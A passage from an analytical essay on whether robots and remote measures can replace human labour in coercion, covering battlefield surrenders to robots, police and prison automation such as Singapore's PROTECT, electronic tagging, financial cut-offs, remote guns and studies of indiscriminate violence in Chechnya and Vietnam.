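Hunger and encirclement may explain more of these surrenders than the robots do. The chief of staff of Ukraine's Third Army Corps says in NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026) that the men were completely surrounded and that units had fired on each other over a single can of meat. Whole units surrendered with their officers. Robots and soldiers both helped bring this about by attacking from behind. Axe (2026) reports in *Armored assaults aren't dead* that robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but infantry still had to ride in and hold the ground.

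People also took custody of the prisoners. In the Third Army Corps' video, Ukrainian soldiers closely guard a long single file of prisoners, herd them into a tight formation and make them hold a roll-call. The soldiers had to feed the prisoners as well.

| Case | Prisoners | Pressure on them | Who took custody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kharkiv region, July 2025 | two, or seventeen in one account | drone strikes, then an approaching robot | Ukrainian soldiers |
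| Near Lyman, January 2026 | three | a robot with a machine gun | not reported |
| Operation Vivaldi, September 2026 | more than 250, by Ukraine's count | encirclement, hunger, drones, robots and infantry | Ukrainian soldiers |

### Whether police could use the same threat

Someone who sees these videos may conclude that robots can already make arrests, since people put up their hands and go where the machine directs them. The threat worked on these soldiers under particular conditions. Roughly, a person gives up if

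p × L > c

where p is how likely he thinks it is that the threat will be carried out, L is how much he would lose if it were, and c is how much he expects to lose by surrendering. For the men in the dugout, p was close to one, because the previous robots had exploded, and L was their lives. For the men encircled in September, refusing meant starving even if no robot came. They could expect food and an eventual prisoner exchange, so c was fairly low, apart from one danger. The corps' chief of staff said Russian forces try to kill their own men when they see them surrendering.

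These conditions seldom hold in police work. A protester sitting on the road knows that officers in most countries will not kill him for it, so p is near zero and a robot's gun adds little. A drunk may not understand the order or may forget it within seconds. A person in a mental health crisis may want to die, so a threat to kill him would not deter him and may even encourage him to charge at the machine. Delarosa, who was sober enough to negotiate with, kept refusing after a sniper had shot him.

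Zelensky's office put Russian losses in the first three phases of Vivaldi at more than 5,000 killed and wounded, alongside the 250 captured, or about 20 casualties for each prisoner. One side supplied all the figures, and many of the dead never had a chance to surrender. Still, an arrest method with anything like that ratio would be useless to a police force that wanted to bring suspects to court.

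A ruler willing to shoot demonstrators could raise p, and his robots would not stay at home as the Leipzig militiamen did. Some crowds would presumably obey. But he would then rely on killing, or a believable threat of it, and would still need people to collect, search and guard those who surrendered.

### Does a police robot need to resemble a police officer?

For now, it seems unrealistic to expect humanoid police robots to make arrests, because of limits in their bodies as well as their software. One problem is weight. The Unitree G1 humanoid weighs about 35 kilograms. On a floor with good grip (a friction coefficient of 0.8), its feet begin to slide when someone pushes it with about 275 N, however strong its motors are, and a push at chest height would probably topple it sooner. A 90-kilogram robot could withstand a push of more than 700 N without sliding, but it could also crush the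 person it fell on. A robot making arrests would also need hands that survive deliberate twisting, and enough sense of touch to stop before the person's joint gives way. The humanoid police robots that Chinese cities have tried so far are largely symbolic.

Training data is also scarce. Developers can record hundreds of demonstrations of shirt folding, but not hundreds of real fights with force sensors on everyone's wrists. Volunteers who act out a struggle hold back to avoid getting hurt. Simulation may fill part of the gap, as it did for walking, but the simulated person would have to panic, bluff and tire as real people do.

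One answer to this pessimism is that a machine need not copy an officer. The Lubbock robot had no legs or fingers and still held a man down for long enough. A low, heavy, padded vehicle that blocked a corridor or shielded officers as they approached might be more useful than any humanoid. *Regulating Police Robots* (2023) also takes a broad view of what a police robot is, sorting them by use, including first response and the use of force, and judges that those equipped to use force will require a systematic rethinking of the rules.

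A more ambitious reply is that police should have fewer such encounters. *Global Perspectives on Addressing Police Misconduct with Robocops* (2026) argues that minimising face-to-face meetings is the key to reducing the harm officers do in them, and that robots are one way to do this. This is persuasive for encounters that do not have to be physical. If a machine deals with a driver's broken tail light, no frightened officer is standing at the window, and a quarrel is less likely to become a fight. The argument is much weaker when a man has already hit a woman and has to be taken away from her. The article's safeguards of responsible use, accountability and openness would matter a great deal in that case, but they do not make a robot able to restrain him.

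Robot skills are improving quickly, so a judgement made in late 2026 may not last, but gathering the evidence to overturn it would take longer than improving the robots. In the study by Bozeman and colleagues, 16 of the 914 people on whom officers used force, or about one in 57, suffered moderate or severe injuries. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a robot injured people no more often than the officers did would require about 170 consecutive struggles without such an injury. At one struggle per 128 arrests, that would take nearly 22,000 arrests, with officers standing by at each one.

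## Guarding prisoners

After an arrest, the police hand the suspect over to guards, who may have to look after him for years. Most prisoners usually obey guards, so guards spend far more hours counting heads, opening doors and answering questions than fighting. Machines can take over much of this routine work.

### Why prisons suit machines

Enforcement is probably easier to automate in a prison than anywhere else. The corridors stay the same for years, so a patrol robot needs only one map. The authorities know who everyone is, so facial recognition on a wing has to match each face against perhaps a thousand others. Locked doors are the main means of confinement. Prisoners also follow a timetable, so software can flag a man who is in the kitchen when he should be in the workshop.

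The state can rebuild a prison to suit its machines, which police can't do with the flats they search. It can bolt down the furniture, fit every door with the same handle and limit what each prisoner keeps in his cell.

A driver sees a checkpoint for a few minutes, but a prisoner may watch the same robot guard every day for years and learn its camera's blind spots and what makes it stop.

The table shows how far automation has got with each part of a prison day.

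| Task | Status in late 2026 | Example | Work left for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | automated in some prisons | cameras recognise faces | find out why a count is wrong |
| Unlocking | assisted | an officer opens electric locks from a control room | decide who may come out |
| Moving | assisted | cameras and wristbands track prisoners | escort the ill and the dangerous |
| Feeding | human | officers and prisoners hand out meals | nearly all of it |
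| Searching cells | human | Singapore wants humanoids to do it | all of it |
| Searching bodies | assisted | X-ray scanners show hidden packages | read the image, recover the package |
| Medical care | assisted | sensors detect falls and abnormal heart rates | examine and treat |
| Watching for suicide | assisted | cameras flag signs of self-harm | enter the cell, talk to the prisoner |
| Settling disputes | human | an officer moves one of two cellmates | all of it |
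| Stopping fights | assisted, on trial | a robot in Singapore carries pepper spray | separate and hold people |
| Handling riots | human | response teams retake a wing | negotiate, enter, restrain |

### Counting, doors and meals

Counting prisoners is one of the few tasks where a machine can save nearly all the labour. If officers count 1,000 prisoners five times a day and need five seconds for each, they spend about seven hours a day counting. Cameras that recognise 99.9 percent of the prisoners would miss an average of one per count. If an officer needs five minutes to find him, the work takes 25 minutes a day, which is 94 percent less.

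A machine may also be harder to fool than a guard. In June 1962 three men escaped from Alcatraz, the island prison off San Francisco, after leaving dummy heads in their beds to deceive the guards who counted prisoners at night. A sensor that detected breathing would probably have exposed the dummies.

Electric locks save officers a lot of walking, but one fault can affect a whole wing. In June 2013 the cell doors in a high-security wing of a Miami jail all opened at once, and several prisoners went after another man, who jumped from an upper level to get away. An officer with a key could hardly have released everyone at once, because he opens one door at a time.

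Robots already move goods around hospitals, so they could presumably bring food trolleys to a wing. But handing out the food lets officers look at everyone. An officer may notice that a man has left his food for the third day running, or that he is giving it to a cellmate he owes money to. If a machine pushed the trays through a hatch, it would have to record such things, and someone would have to interpret them.

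### Searching prisoners and cells

English prisons use X-ray scanners that can show a package inside a prisoner's body that a pat-down would miss. Staff still have to interpret the image and either wait for the prisoner to pass the package or call a doctor. Hong Kong's prison service has tested a robotic arm that searches new arrivals' excrement for swallowed drugs.

Singapore is studying the use of humanoid robots for routine cell searches and yard checks in prisons (AsiaOne, *Home Team aims to deploy first humanoid robot alongside officers by 2028*, 2026). On 30 September 2026 its Home Team (the police, the prison service and the other agencies under its home affairs ministry) opened a centre for developing humanoid robots. The government has committed about $100 million to the centre, which has a mock prison cell where robots can train (Sun, *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home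 Team officers by 2028*, 2026). The first humanoid is supposed to carry out "defined tasks" alongside officers by 2028 (AsiaOne, 2026).

The developers still have to solve the problems of touch and grip found in other humanoids. For cell searches, they plan to improve robotic arms, the precision of finger movements and high-resolution touch sensors, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). The robots also have to learn new surroundings. AsiaOne notes that a robot trained on a factory floor cannot necessarily work safely at an incident scene. The centre collects training data from motion capture, teleoperation, human demonstrations and simulation.

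The target date has already slipped. Sun (2025) reported in *Home Team Humanoid Robots to be Deployed by Mid-2027* that humans would control the first robots remotely, with supervised autonomy from 2029. The tasks named then were firefighting, hazardous materials and search and rescue. HTX, the Home Team's technology agency, also gave mid-2027 as the date for its remotely operated robots. A robot that an officer steers through a cell search would meet the 2028 target but save him little time.

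A prison cell is much easier to search than a home. Cells in one prison look alike, hold few belongings and stand empty while the prisoners are at work, so a slow robot would be less of a nuisance. If a cell contains 60 things to check, an officer who takes 20 seconds for each would finish in 20 minutes. A robot that took three minutes for each, as the leading language model did on Playground's hardest tasks, would need three hours. At two cells a day, it would get through 500 cells in about eight months. That might be enough for routine checks, but it would be too slow for a surprise search of a whole wing, because prisoners at the far end would have all day to get rid of anything they were hiding.

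### Illness and suicide

Machines could save lives by monitoring prisoners for emergencies at night, when few officers are on duty. A person who stops breathing can suffer brain damage within about four minutes, so an officer who looks into a cell every 15 minutes may easily arrive too late.

Officers sometimes skip the checks. On the night in August 2019 when the financier Jeffrey Epstein died in a federal jail in New York, two officers did not make their rounds and signed forms stating that they had. Sensors would not depend on officers to report honestly, but equipment can fail too, and many of the jail's cameras were not recording that night because of a fault.

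The medical centre of Singapore's Changi prison complex has a system that detects falls and abnormal heart rates, according to Singapore Prison Service's *Prison News* (2025), which also mentions a separate system for monitoring life signs. In 2026, Harris County, Texas, whose jail has faced years of scrutiny over deaths and staff shortages, asked companies about AI cameras that could alert staff to medical emergencies. ABC News' *Texas county explores AI-powered cameras to monitor jail inmates, improve emergency response* (2026) quotes Tracy Woodson-Smith, whose son Kevin died after a medical emergency at the jail in 2023. She thinks such a camera could have shown the guards that something was wrong. The county had not decided whether to buy anything, so there is no evidence yet from the jail on how well the cameras work.

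False alarms would be common but perhaps tolerable. Suppose a jail fits sensors in 500 cells and each gives one false alarm per 1,000 hours. The jail would then get four false alarms in an eight-hour night. If two officers spend five minutes on each, responding takes 40 minutes of staff time, while hourly rounds at ten seconds a cell would take about 11 hours.

With four false alarms a night and one real emergency a month, more than 99 in 100 alarms would be false, and an officer who has answered hundreds of them may stop hurrying. The jail might also cancel the rounds, and then nobody would find the prisoners whose emergencies the sensors missed. On camera, a prisoner who has collapsed under a blanket or just out of view may appear to be asleep.

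Even if a perfect sensor raises the alarm after 30 seconds, officers have only three and a half minutes to get through several locked doors, open the cell and begin resuscitation. The jail can therefore drop most visual checks, but it still needs officers close by at night.

Preventing suicide also means noticing despair before an emergency. Singapore is piloting a video visiting system that, according to the prison service's magazine, detects signs of emotional distress as well as forbidden phone use. A prisoner may hide his distress from a camera but show it to an officer he trusts, or the reverse. Either way, someone has to talk with him afterwards.

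### Why guards bargain with prisoners

Much of a guard's work is getting prisoners to do things they would rather not do, such as going back to their cells at six o'clock. The sociologist Gresham Sykes studied how guards did this at a maximum-security prison in Trenton, New Jersey, and argued in *The Society of Captives* (1958) that their power was much weaker than it looked.

The guards formally had total control, but the prisoners felt no duty to obey, and force was a clumsy way to make them. Guards can drag a man to a workshop, but that doesn't make him work once he is there. The guards were also greatly outnumbered, so they could not have used force on everyone at once.

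Punishments and rewards did not help much either. Because the prisoners had already lost their freedom and most of their comforts, further losses made little difference. They had privileges such as letters and visits from the start, so guards could take these away but had few extra rewards to offer.

The guards bargained with the prisoners because superiors judged a guard by whether his wing was quiet, which only the prisoners could ensure. A guard would overlook minor offences, such as an extra snack in a cell, and in return the prisoners behaved when it mattered. Guards and prisoners also spent all day together, and friendships made guards enforce the rules less strictly. Some guards let trusted prisoners take over their chores. Guards also had a personal reason to be lenient, because if prisoners rioted and took a guard hostage, his life might depend on how he had treated them.

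Sykes called this the corruption of authority, but he thought it kept the prison running. When officials tried to regain control by enforcing the rules strictly, they broke up the arrangements that had given the more settled prisoners a stake in keeping order. He partly blamed such a crackdown for the riots at Trenton in 1952.

A camera that reports every offence could have the same effect as a crackdown. If software records every swapped cigarette and the prison punishes each one, officers have nothing left to overlook. Managers could set the software to ignore small offences, but then every prisoner would get the same leniency whether or not he helped keep the peace. A language model could perhaps bargain better by recording who calmed an argument last week and recommending him for a better job. Prisoners would presumably learn to stage arguments so that they could calm them, as they may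 already do with guards.

Officers also pick up information from these dealings. *Prison News* quotes an officer at a centre for young offenders who spends much of his time doing physical training, drills and music with them and talking about their backgrounds and plans. Contact like this is how an officer learns that one boy owes another money. Prisoners can't easily mention a debt in passing if an automated gate has replaced the officer, and reporting it through a tablet leaves a record that could get them hurt.

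Sykes studied one American prison in the 1950s. Guards today have better cameras, stronger locks and more ways to separate people, so they may depend less on prisoners' goodwill. His argument also applies mainly to prisons where people work, eat and exercise together, because guards have less need to bargain with prisoners who are all kept in single cells.

The authorities can retake a prison by force, but the assault can kill many people. When New York state police and guards retook the Attica prison from rioters in September 1971, they shot dead 29 prisoners and 10 hostages. Prisoners couldn't bargain with a captured robot as they can with a captured guard. After a riot, though, the authorities would still need prisoners to return to their cells and to eat, wash and work without a fight each time.

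### From South Korea's robot guard to Singapore's PROTECT

Attempts to put robots on prison wings go back to at least 2012, when South Korean researchers tested three robot guards at a prison in Pohang. The four-wheeled robots, about 1.5 metres tall, were meant to patrol the corridors, use their cameras to recognise violence or suicidal behaviour, and let an officer in the control room talk to prisoners. The developers considered adding body searches later but said this was still some way off. There is no sign that South Korean prisons went on to rely on the robots.

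Singapore's PROTECT (Prisons RObot To Eradicate Conflicts and Threats) can use force. Mujibah (2026), in *Robots to be deployed to stop fights in Singapore prisons*, describes a machine that is 157 centimetres tall and weighs 510 kilograms. Before officers arrive, it can warn prisoners to move, then fire pepper spray at those who disobey for about 20 seconds from up to 5 metres away. The Singapore Prison Service (2026) says it can also use a loud acoustic device or a distracting light.

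The PROTECT robot, which the prison service calls autonomous, has supervised autonomy only on patrol, when it follows set routes and steers round obstacles. If a fight breaks out, an officer in a control centre sends the robot there, watches its video, gives orders through its loudspeaker and decides whether to spray. Mujibah reports that the robot cannot yet detect a situation and act on it by itself.

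At a press demonstration in September 2026, two officers played fighting prisoners. The robot, under remote control, pushed through a plastic chair and sprayed them with water. Both men knew what the robot would do, and the chair was a minor obstacle. Real prisoners could overturn heavy tables, throw a blanket over the cameras or keep fighting with their eyes shut. The robot has a tamper alarm that would alert officers if someone interfered with it.

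The robot's 510-kilogram weight makes it hard to tip over but more dangerous in a collision. At 1.5 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, it carries as much energy as an 80-kilogram man running at 3.8 metres per second. If it broke down in a doorway, it could block the officers it was supposed to help. Its spray may hit the victim of an assault as well as the attacker.

Three prisons, which the service has not named, were each due to get one robot for a three-month trial from October 2026. The robots help during yard sessions and do not patrol round the clock, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (2026). Officers in the yard currently have to watch for threats while handling prisoners' questions and requests. The service will decide on wider use after the trial. It had published no results by early December.

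The trial is probably too small to show whether the robots reduce violence. Singapore's prisons recorded 76.7 assaults per 10,000 inmates in 2025, up from 54.4 in 2024. If each of the three prisons holds 1,000 people, that rate would mean about six assaults across all three in three months, and only some of those would happen in the yard. A fall from two yard fights to none could easily be luck. The trial can still show whether the robots break down, how fast they reach a fight and whether prisoners learn to get around them.

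PROTECT seems to have grown out of earlier experiments. SPEAR, the prison service's emergency response unit, tested a robot with live video, an irritant spray and a distracting light, according to a news report reposted by the security trade show Milipol Asia-Pacific. A SPEAR officer said the unit's use of technology was unrelated to the assault rate. The minister Sim (2026) announced the PROTECT trial in *Committee of Supply Debate 2026 on “Building a Future-Oriented Home Team”*, where she presented new technology as a way to keep Singapore safe despite a shortage of staff.

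### Smart prisons in Hong Kong and mainland China

Hong Kong and mainland China have concentrated on sensors rather than robots. From 2019 Hong Kong's prison service tested wristbands that track prisoners' pulse and location, along with cameras whose software flags fights, self-harm and collapses. In 2021 it opened Tai Tam Gap, a small women's prison, as its first smart prison.

The *South China Morning Post* reported in 2019 that Yancheng, a prison near Beijing, was installing cameras and sensors in every cell. Software would track each prisoner all day and produce a daily report on his behaviour. If a prisoner paced for a long time, the system might alert a guard. Prisoners often pace, so either the guards would get many pointless alerts or the prisoners would learn to sit still.

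These systems mostly help officers notice things. Neither prison seems to have published how many officers it employed before and after installing the equipment, so it is hard to know whether it reduced the number of officers needed or just gave them more information.

Singapore has published a few figures on saved labour, all for office work. Two are estimates by teams competing for a prize. A team of prison staff proposed an AI tool to screen the photographs that families send to prisoners and estimated that it would save up to 832 hours a year. Another team proposed software to manage placements in community programmes and expected it to take over more than a third of one employee's workload. Together the two tools would save roughly three quarters of one full-time job.

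### Staff shortages, assaults and abuse

Prisons can't easily cut jobs by automating part of a guard's work. A post staffed around the clock needs 4.2 people working 40 hours a week, or about five to cover leave and sickness. If software takes over two thirds of the work but somebody must still be there to respond, the prison needs the same five people. It saves their wages only if it can close the post, for instance by having one team cover two wings at night.

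Between 2010 and 2014 the government cut the number of frontline prison officers in England and Wales by about a quarter, without machines to replace them, while the number of prisoners hardly changed. By 2018 recorded assaults on staff had more than tripled. New synthetic drugs spread through the prisons in the same years, so the cuts were not the only cause. But inexperienced officers with no time to talk to prisoners had little chance of hearing about debts and grudges before they led to violence.

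Guards can also refuse to work, and a prison breaks down much faster without its staff than an office does. In February 2025 thousands of officers in New York's state prisons went on strike without their union's approval. The state called in the National Guard and, after three weeks, dismissed more than 2,000 officers who had not returned. The prisons had electric doors and cameras, but the governor still needed thousands of soldiers to run them. More automation might have let her use fewer. It would also have weakened the strikers' bargaining position, which a government may see as an advantage.

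Protecting prisoners from guards is a better argument for machines. In December 2024, officers at Marcy, another New York prison, beat a handcuffed prisoner named Robert Brooks, who died the next day. The officers had not switched on their body cameras, but the cameras recorded the beating in standby mode, and prosecutors charged several of the officers. A robot would not have joined in out of anger or loyalty to its colleagues, and it would not smuggle in phones for money. But an officer can also abuse a prisoner with remote-controlled pepper spray, and a recording protects prisoners only if someone outside the prison sees it.

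Singapore plans to use the time that machines save for more contact with prisoners. Its minister Edwin Tong said at the opening of the humanoid centre that robots should take the routine, dangerous and physically demanding work and leave officers the work that calls for empathy, judgement and leadership. This would fit Sykes's account of how prisons run. The plan depends on the budget, because a finance ministry may prefer to spend less on wages.

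Prisoners could then become very isolated. One prisoner might get meals through a hatch, see family on a screen, send requests through a tablet and go for days without speaking to anyone in person. American supermax prisons, which hold people alone in their cells for about 23 hours a day, have come close to this for decades. Officers there open the doors from a control booth and speak through intercoms. Many prisoners in such conditions become mentally ill or harm themselves.

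Isolation has not saved labour either. Supermax prisons typically cost two or three times as much to run per prisoner as ordinary ones. Prisoners who live together walk to their own meals and do much of the cooking and cleaning. When a prisoner is confined to his cell, staff have to bring him everything, and two or three officers may have to handcuff him and escort him to a shower. Robots that carried trays and steered wheelchairs could take over part of this work. A government could also reduce staff without robots by giving prisoners fewer showers, slower medical help and nobody to talk to.

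## Control without close contact: confinement, tagging, cut-offs and destruction

A government that is short of guards can also control people from a distance instead of imprisoning them. This is the best objection to the idea that rulers will always need people to carry out coercion. No robot can handcuff a struggling man, but that may not matter to a ruler who can close the man's road, freeze his bank account or blow up his house. Still, someone usually has to act when people ignore such measures, and some of these measures destroy things a ruler normally wants, such as tax revenue or a suspect who can answer questions.

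### Closing roads and sealing areas

Closing a road removes the need for soldiers to stop and check people on it. If four roads lead into a village, guarding each with two soldiers at a time, around the clock in eight-hour shifts, takes 24 soldiers a day. If the army blocks three of the roads with concrete, it needs only six. Most of Israel's 925 obstacles in the West Bank save labour in the same way.

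Concrete blocks do not stop people from walking across the fields, so the army still needs patrols to catch them. The blocks also keep out the tax collector and the lorry that takes the village's olives to market.

Confining people to their homes takes more work, because someone has to bring them food. In spring 2022 Shanghai shut most of its 25 million residents in their homes or housing compounds for about two months to stop the coronavirus. The city had fences, cameras and an app that showed each person's health status, but it still needed workers and volunteers to deliver food, guard gates and test everyone repeatedly. Other provinces sent more than 38,000 medical staff. A ruler who did not care about residents' health could run a lockdown with far fewer people, but would still lose economic output. Shanghai's was 13.7 percent lower in the second quarter than a year earlier.

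### Tags and phone check-ins

Electronic monitoring is supposed to replace guarding. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) monitors about 180,000 people outside detention. Some wear a GPS ankle monitor, and others use a phone app that checks their face, voice and location (Documented, 2025). A third group reports by telephone, and software compares their voices with stored voiceprints.

The app costs about $4 per person per day, compared with roughly $150 for detention, according to Biometric Update. The saving in labour could be as large. Suppose 10,000 people wear tags and 1 percent of the tags raise an alert each day because of a flat battery, a lost signal or a cut strap. If 90 of these 100 alerts each take a ten-minute call and the other ten each take two officers three hours, the alerts require about 75 hours of work a day. Guarding the same people in detention, with one guard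 on duty around the clock for every 50, would require 4,800 hours a day.

However, this saving is real only if the person would otherwise be in a cell. The table combines figures from Documented, TRAC's *ICE Immigration Detention* (2026) and a later update from TRAC, a US data project.

| Date | In ICE detention | Monitored outside detention |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | about 37,000 | over 179,000 |
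| Late summer 2025 | about 60,000 | 182,617 |
| February 2026 | 68,289 | 179,991 |
| April 2026 | 60,311 | 180,701 |

ICE detention grew by about 85 percent between September 2024 and February 2026, while the number of people monitored hardly changed. If tags had been replacing detention, monitoring should have risen as detention fell. In October 2024 ICE monitored only 2.4 percent of the roughly 7.6 million people with cases outside detention. Many of those it monitored would probably have been free otherwise, so monitoring them adds work compared with leaving them alone.

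ICE has also moved towards the more expensive equipment. In a June 2025 memo, it told staff to fit ankle monitors "whenever possible", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE moves to shackle some 180,000 immigrants with GPS ankle monitors* (2025). By September 2026, their use had risen by 76 percent in a year, according to Shakur's *ICE ankle monitor use jumped 76% in one year* (2026). Terpstra's *The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors* (2026) found that the change earns significant revenue for the largest private operator of ICE detention centres.

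When someone cuts off a tag, officers have to find and arrest him, and the tag shows only where he left it. ICE evidently arrests some people at their appointments, since the memo applied to those whom officers were "not" arresting when they reported. Officers don't have to search for these people, who come to them. But if many appointments end in arrest, more people will presumably stop turning up.

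The state loses less by tagging people than by using most other substitutes, because the wearer can still work, pay tax and answer questions. But tagging can reduce the state's legitimacy. The family of a 20-year-old Haitian immigrant who died in Springfield, Ohio, told Shakur's station that fear of deportation and the stress of the monitor had contributed to his death. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project lists a June 2026 lawsuit against the ankle-monitor policy.

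### Frozen accounts and blocked travel

In February 2022 Canada used emergency powers against lorry drivers and other protesters who had occupied the centre of Ottawa for three weeks. Banks froze about 280 accounts holding roughly C$8 million. A bank employee can freeze an account in minutes, whereas several officers may need an hour to remove one protester from a lorry. The threat of frozen accounts probably persuaded some people to go home, but police from across the country still had to clear the streets, arresting nearly 200 people. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that the government's use of the powers had been unreasonable.

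Travel bans need even less labour because a computer can enforce them when someone tries to buy a ticket. According to official figures, China blocked 17.5 million attempts to buy plane tickets and 5.5 million to buy train tickets in 2018, mostly by people whom courts had blacklisted for unpaid debts or other defaults. If an official had needed five minutes for each refusal, the refusals would have taken about 1.9 million hours, or a year's work for roughly 1,000 people. A debtor can still travel by car, but the ban gives him a reason to pay, which is what the state wants.

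Cut-offs replace some of the work of bailiffs and police, but they are a poor way to stop someone who has little money in the bank or has friends who will pay for him. People who fear having their accounts frozen may also keep their savings in cash, which makes them harder to tax and to watch. Some people endure a cut-off rather than comply, as the passport refusers in Luhansk did.

### Guns at the fence

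Remote-controlled guns replace guards who stop people at a barrier. Israel installed such guns along its fence with Gaza from about 2008, and soldiers aimed and fired them from control rooms. Suppose a 60-kilometre fence has a guard post every 500 metres. Keeping one soldier at each of the 120 posts around the clock takes about 600 people, allowing for leave and sickness. If a gun replaces the guard at each post and one operator can watch four guns, 150 people are enough.

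Ukraine has used armed robots to hold ground in a similar way. The Lowy Institute reports that one robot with a machine gun held a position for about 45 days. A Ukrainian corps commander has argued that units with ground robots could need up to 30 percent fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026, though he has an interest in promoting the robots.

Soldiers can use the remote guns against someone who ignores a warning without going near him, as long as the guns work. On 7 October 2023 Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on the guns and communication towers, and its fighters broke through the fence in dozens of places. They and others who followed them killed about 1,200 people. The army had kept relatively few soldiers near the fence, partly because it trusted the barrier, and reinforcements took hours to reach some villages. A barrier with remote weapons therefore still needs staff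 on standby, and it needs many if the other side can attack in many places at once.

An operator also can't use a gun to find out why a man is approaching the fence. If the operator kills him, nobody can question him or put him on trial, and if he was a farmer looking for a goat, his family and neighbours have a new grievance. Less-lethal weapons reduce this problem. In 2022 the Israeli army mounted remote-controlled launchers for tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets in Hebron and above the Aroub refugee camp. The launchers can drive a crowd away, but soldiers still have to go in to arrest someone.

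### Destroying a building instead of searching it

Soldiers can avoid a dangerous search by blowing up the building. Ynet's *How IDF uses explosive-laden APCs to clear booby-trapped areas in Gaza* explains that the Israeli army packs old M113 armoured personnel carriers with tons of explosives and detonates them remotely before troops enter. The Jerusalem Post reported that this was standard procedure by June 2025, and in September officers said its use had tripled.

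Arab News' *How Israel’s multi-ton truck bombs ripped through Gaza City* (2026), a Reuters investigation, estimates that each vehicle bomb carried between one and three tons of explosives. About 650 buildings in and around two districts of Gaza City were destroyed in the six weeks before the October 2025 ceasefire. Reuters could not establish how many the vehicle bombs destroyed, because the Israeli army was also using air strikes and bulldozers. Gaza's civil defence service says the army detonated as many as 20 vehicle bombs a day.

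JNS reports that the army estimates the vehicles set off thousands of hidden charges and saved many soldiers' lives. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said Hamas had placed explosives in "just about every single building" in evacuated areas, which Hamas denies. But the army did not always use the vehicles in place of a search. Soldiers quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre called them a cheaper alternative to air strikes, and a security source told Reuters that the army used more of them partly because the United States had held back heavy bombs and bulldozers.

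Destroying a building instead of searching it may save only a modest number of working hours. At 2.2 hours per flat, officers would need 22 working hours to search a building with ten flats by hand. If five soldiers each spend two hours loading and steering a vehicle, destroying the building takes 10 working hours. The main advantage is that no soldier has to open a door that may be wired to a bomb.

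But when the army blows up a building, it loses any phones, documents and people it could have questioned inside. Its declared aims in Gaza City included freeing hostages, which it could not do by blowing up the building they were in. Residents also lose their homes. Hesham Badawi told Reuters that one explosion left him and 41 relatives homeless, and that nobody had warned them. Israel had ordered everyone to leave the city, but the UN estimated that 600,000 to 700,000 people stayed. When people stay despite such an order, the army can hold its fire, send soldiers to move them or risk killing them.

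Ukraine has used a smaller version against enemy soldiers. In January 2026 one of its brigades released footage of a ground robot with 12 anti-tank mines attacking Russian troops in a building. Twelve such mines hold roughly 90 kilograms of explosive, less than a tenth of what the lightest Israeli vehicles carried. One Ukrainian officer said ground robots fail to reach their destination four times out of five in some conditions. At that rate, a unit would use five robots and 60 mines, on average, for each robot that arrived. The Lowy Institute says Ukraine still needs soldiers to clear buildings in towns.

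### Whether crude force works

Kalyvas pointed out that armed groups tend to punish whole villages when they lack information. Zhukov (2022) writes in *Repression Works*, "Violence is a substitute for information." Most scholars have thought it a bad substitute, because people who may be killed whatever they do have less reason to stay out of a rebellion. Two careful studies of the question reached opposite results.

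#### Shelling in Chechnya

*Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall, 2009) examined 159 Russian artillery strikes on towns and villages in Chechnya between 2000 and 2005. One base fired at random times to make it risky for rebels to move. Most strikes from a second base were accidents or the work of drunk soldiers. Whether a village was hit therefore had little to do with how rebellious its residents were.

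Lyall paired each shelled village with a similar one that had escaped shelling. He matched the pairs on features such as population, poverty and altitude, and on how often rebels had attacked and Russian forces had carried out sweeps there. He then compared the average number of rebel attacks in the 90 days before and after each strike. It fell from 2.11 to 1.50 in the shelled villages and from 2.15 to 2.05 in the others. The effect of shelling is the difference between the two changes:

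(1.50 − 2.11) − (2.05 − 2.15) = −0.51

That is about 24 percent fewer attacks. Attacks did not increase in neighbouring villages, so the rebels had not simply moved there. The strikes killed at least 265 people.

The study does not show that artillery can replace soldiers, because Russia also had nearly 80,000 soldiers in Chechnya, who regularly surrounded villages and went in to check residents' identities. In the 90 days before a strike, there was about one such sweep for every two villages in the comparison. Lyall also warns against drawing conclusions about the outcome of a war from 90-day periods, and could not test whether winning residents over would have worked better.

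#### Bombing in Vietnam

Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, found that US bombing strengthened the communist Viet Cong in South Vietnam. A computer combined the answers to 169 questions into a security score between 1 and 5 for each hamlet, but planners saw only the score rounded to the nearest whole number. Hamlets scoring 2.49 and 2.51 were practically alike, but the first was rounded to 2 and the second to 3, and US aircraft were more likely to bomb the first. Dell and Querubin compared hamlets just above and below these cut-offs to separate the effect of bombing from the reasons for it.

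Going from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance that a village had a Viet Cong guerrilla squad by 27 percentage points, compared with an average of 38 percent, and the chance of a Viet Cong attack on local forces, officials or civilians by 9 points. The local government became 25 points less likely to collect taxes, and access to primary school fell by 16 points. Few people left their villages, although some American strategists had hoped that bombing would drive peasants into cities, where the government could control them more easily.

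Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets near a border between two military regions. The US Army relied on heavy firepower on one side, while the Marines on the other placed small units in villages, worked with local security forces and built schools and roads. The Viet Cong attacked less on the Marines' side, and residents there thought better of the Americans and of their own government. The Army and the Marines may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that close contact had benefits that firepower did not.

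#### Why the results differ

The studies measure partly different things. Lyall counts attacks over three months, while Dell and Querubin also look at taxes, schools and local organisations. A frightened village might attack less and still refuse to pay tax. But the difference in measures can't fully explain the different results, because attacks rose in Vietnam. Bombed hamlets there also tended to be bombed again, because those that became less secure got lower scores in the next quarter, which made them more likely targets.

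The rebels' circumstances also differed. The Chechen fighters were short of men and divided among themselves, and their number fell from at least 10,000 to fewer than 1,000 by 2005. The Viet Cong had help from North Vietnam and the Soviet Union, and many Vietnamese saw the Americans as successors to the French colonisers, so the Viet Cong could probably replace their losses more easily.

Zhukov suggests that moderate repression provokes people, but extreme repression kills or frightens off rebels faster than they can find recruits. In his data on Chechnya, a district with 100 government operations in a month had about 18 rebel attacks the next month, while a district with 250 had fewer than one. He found a similar rise and fall in most of the conflicts he examined in 71 other countries.

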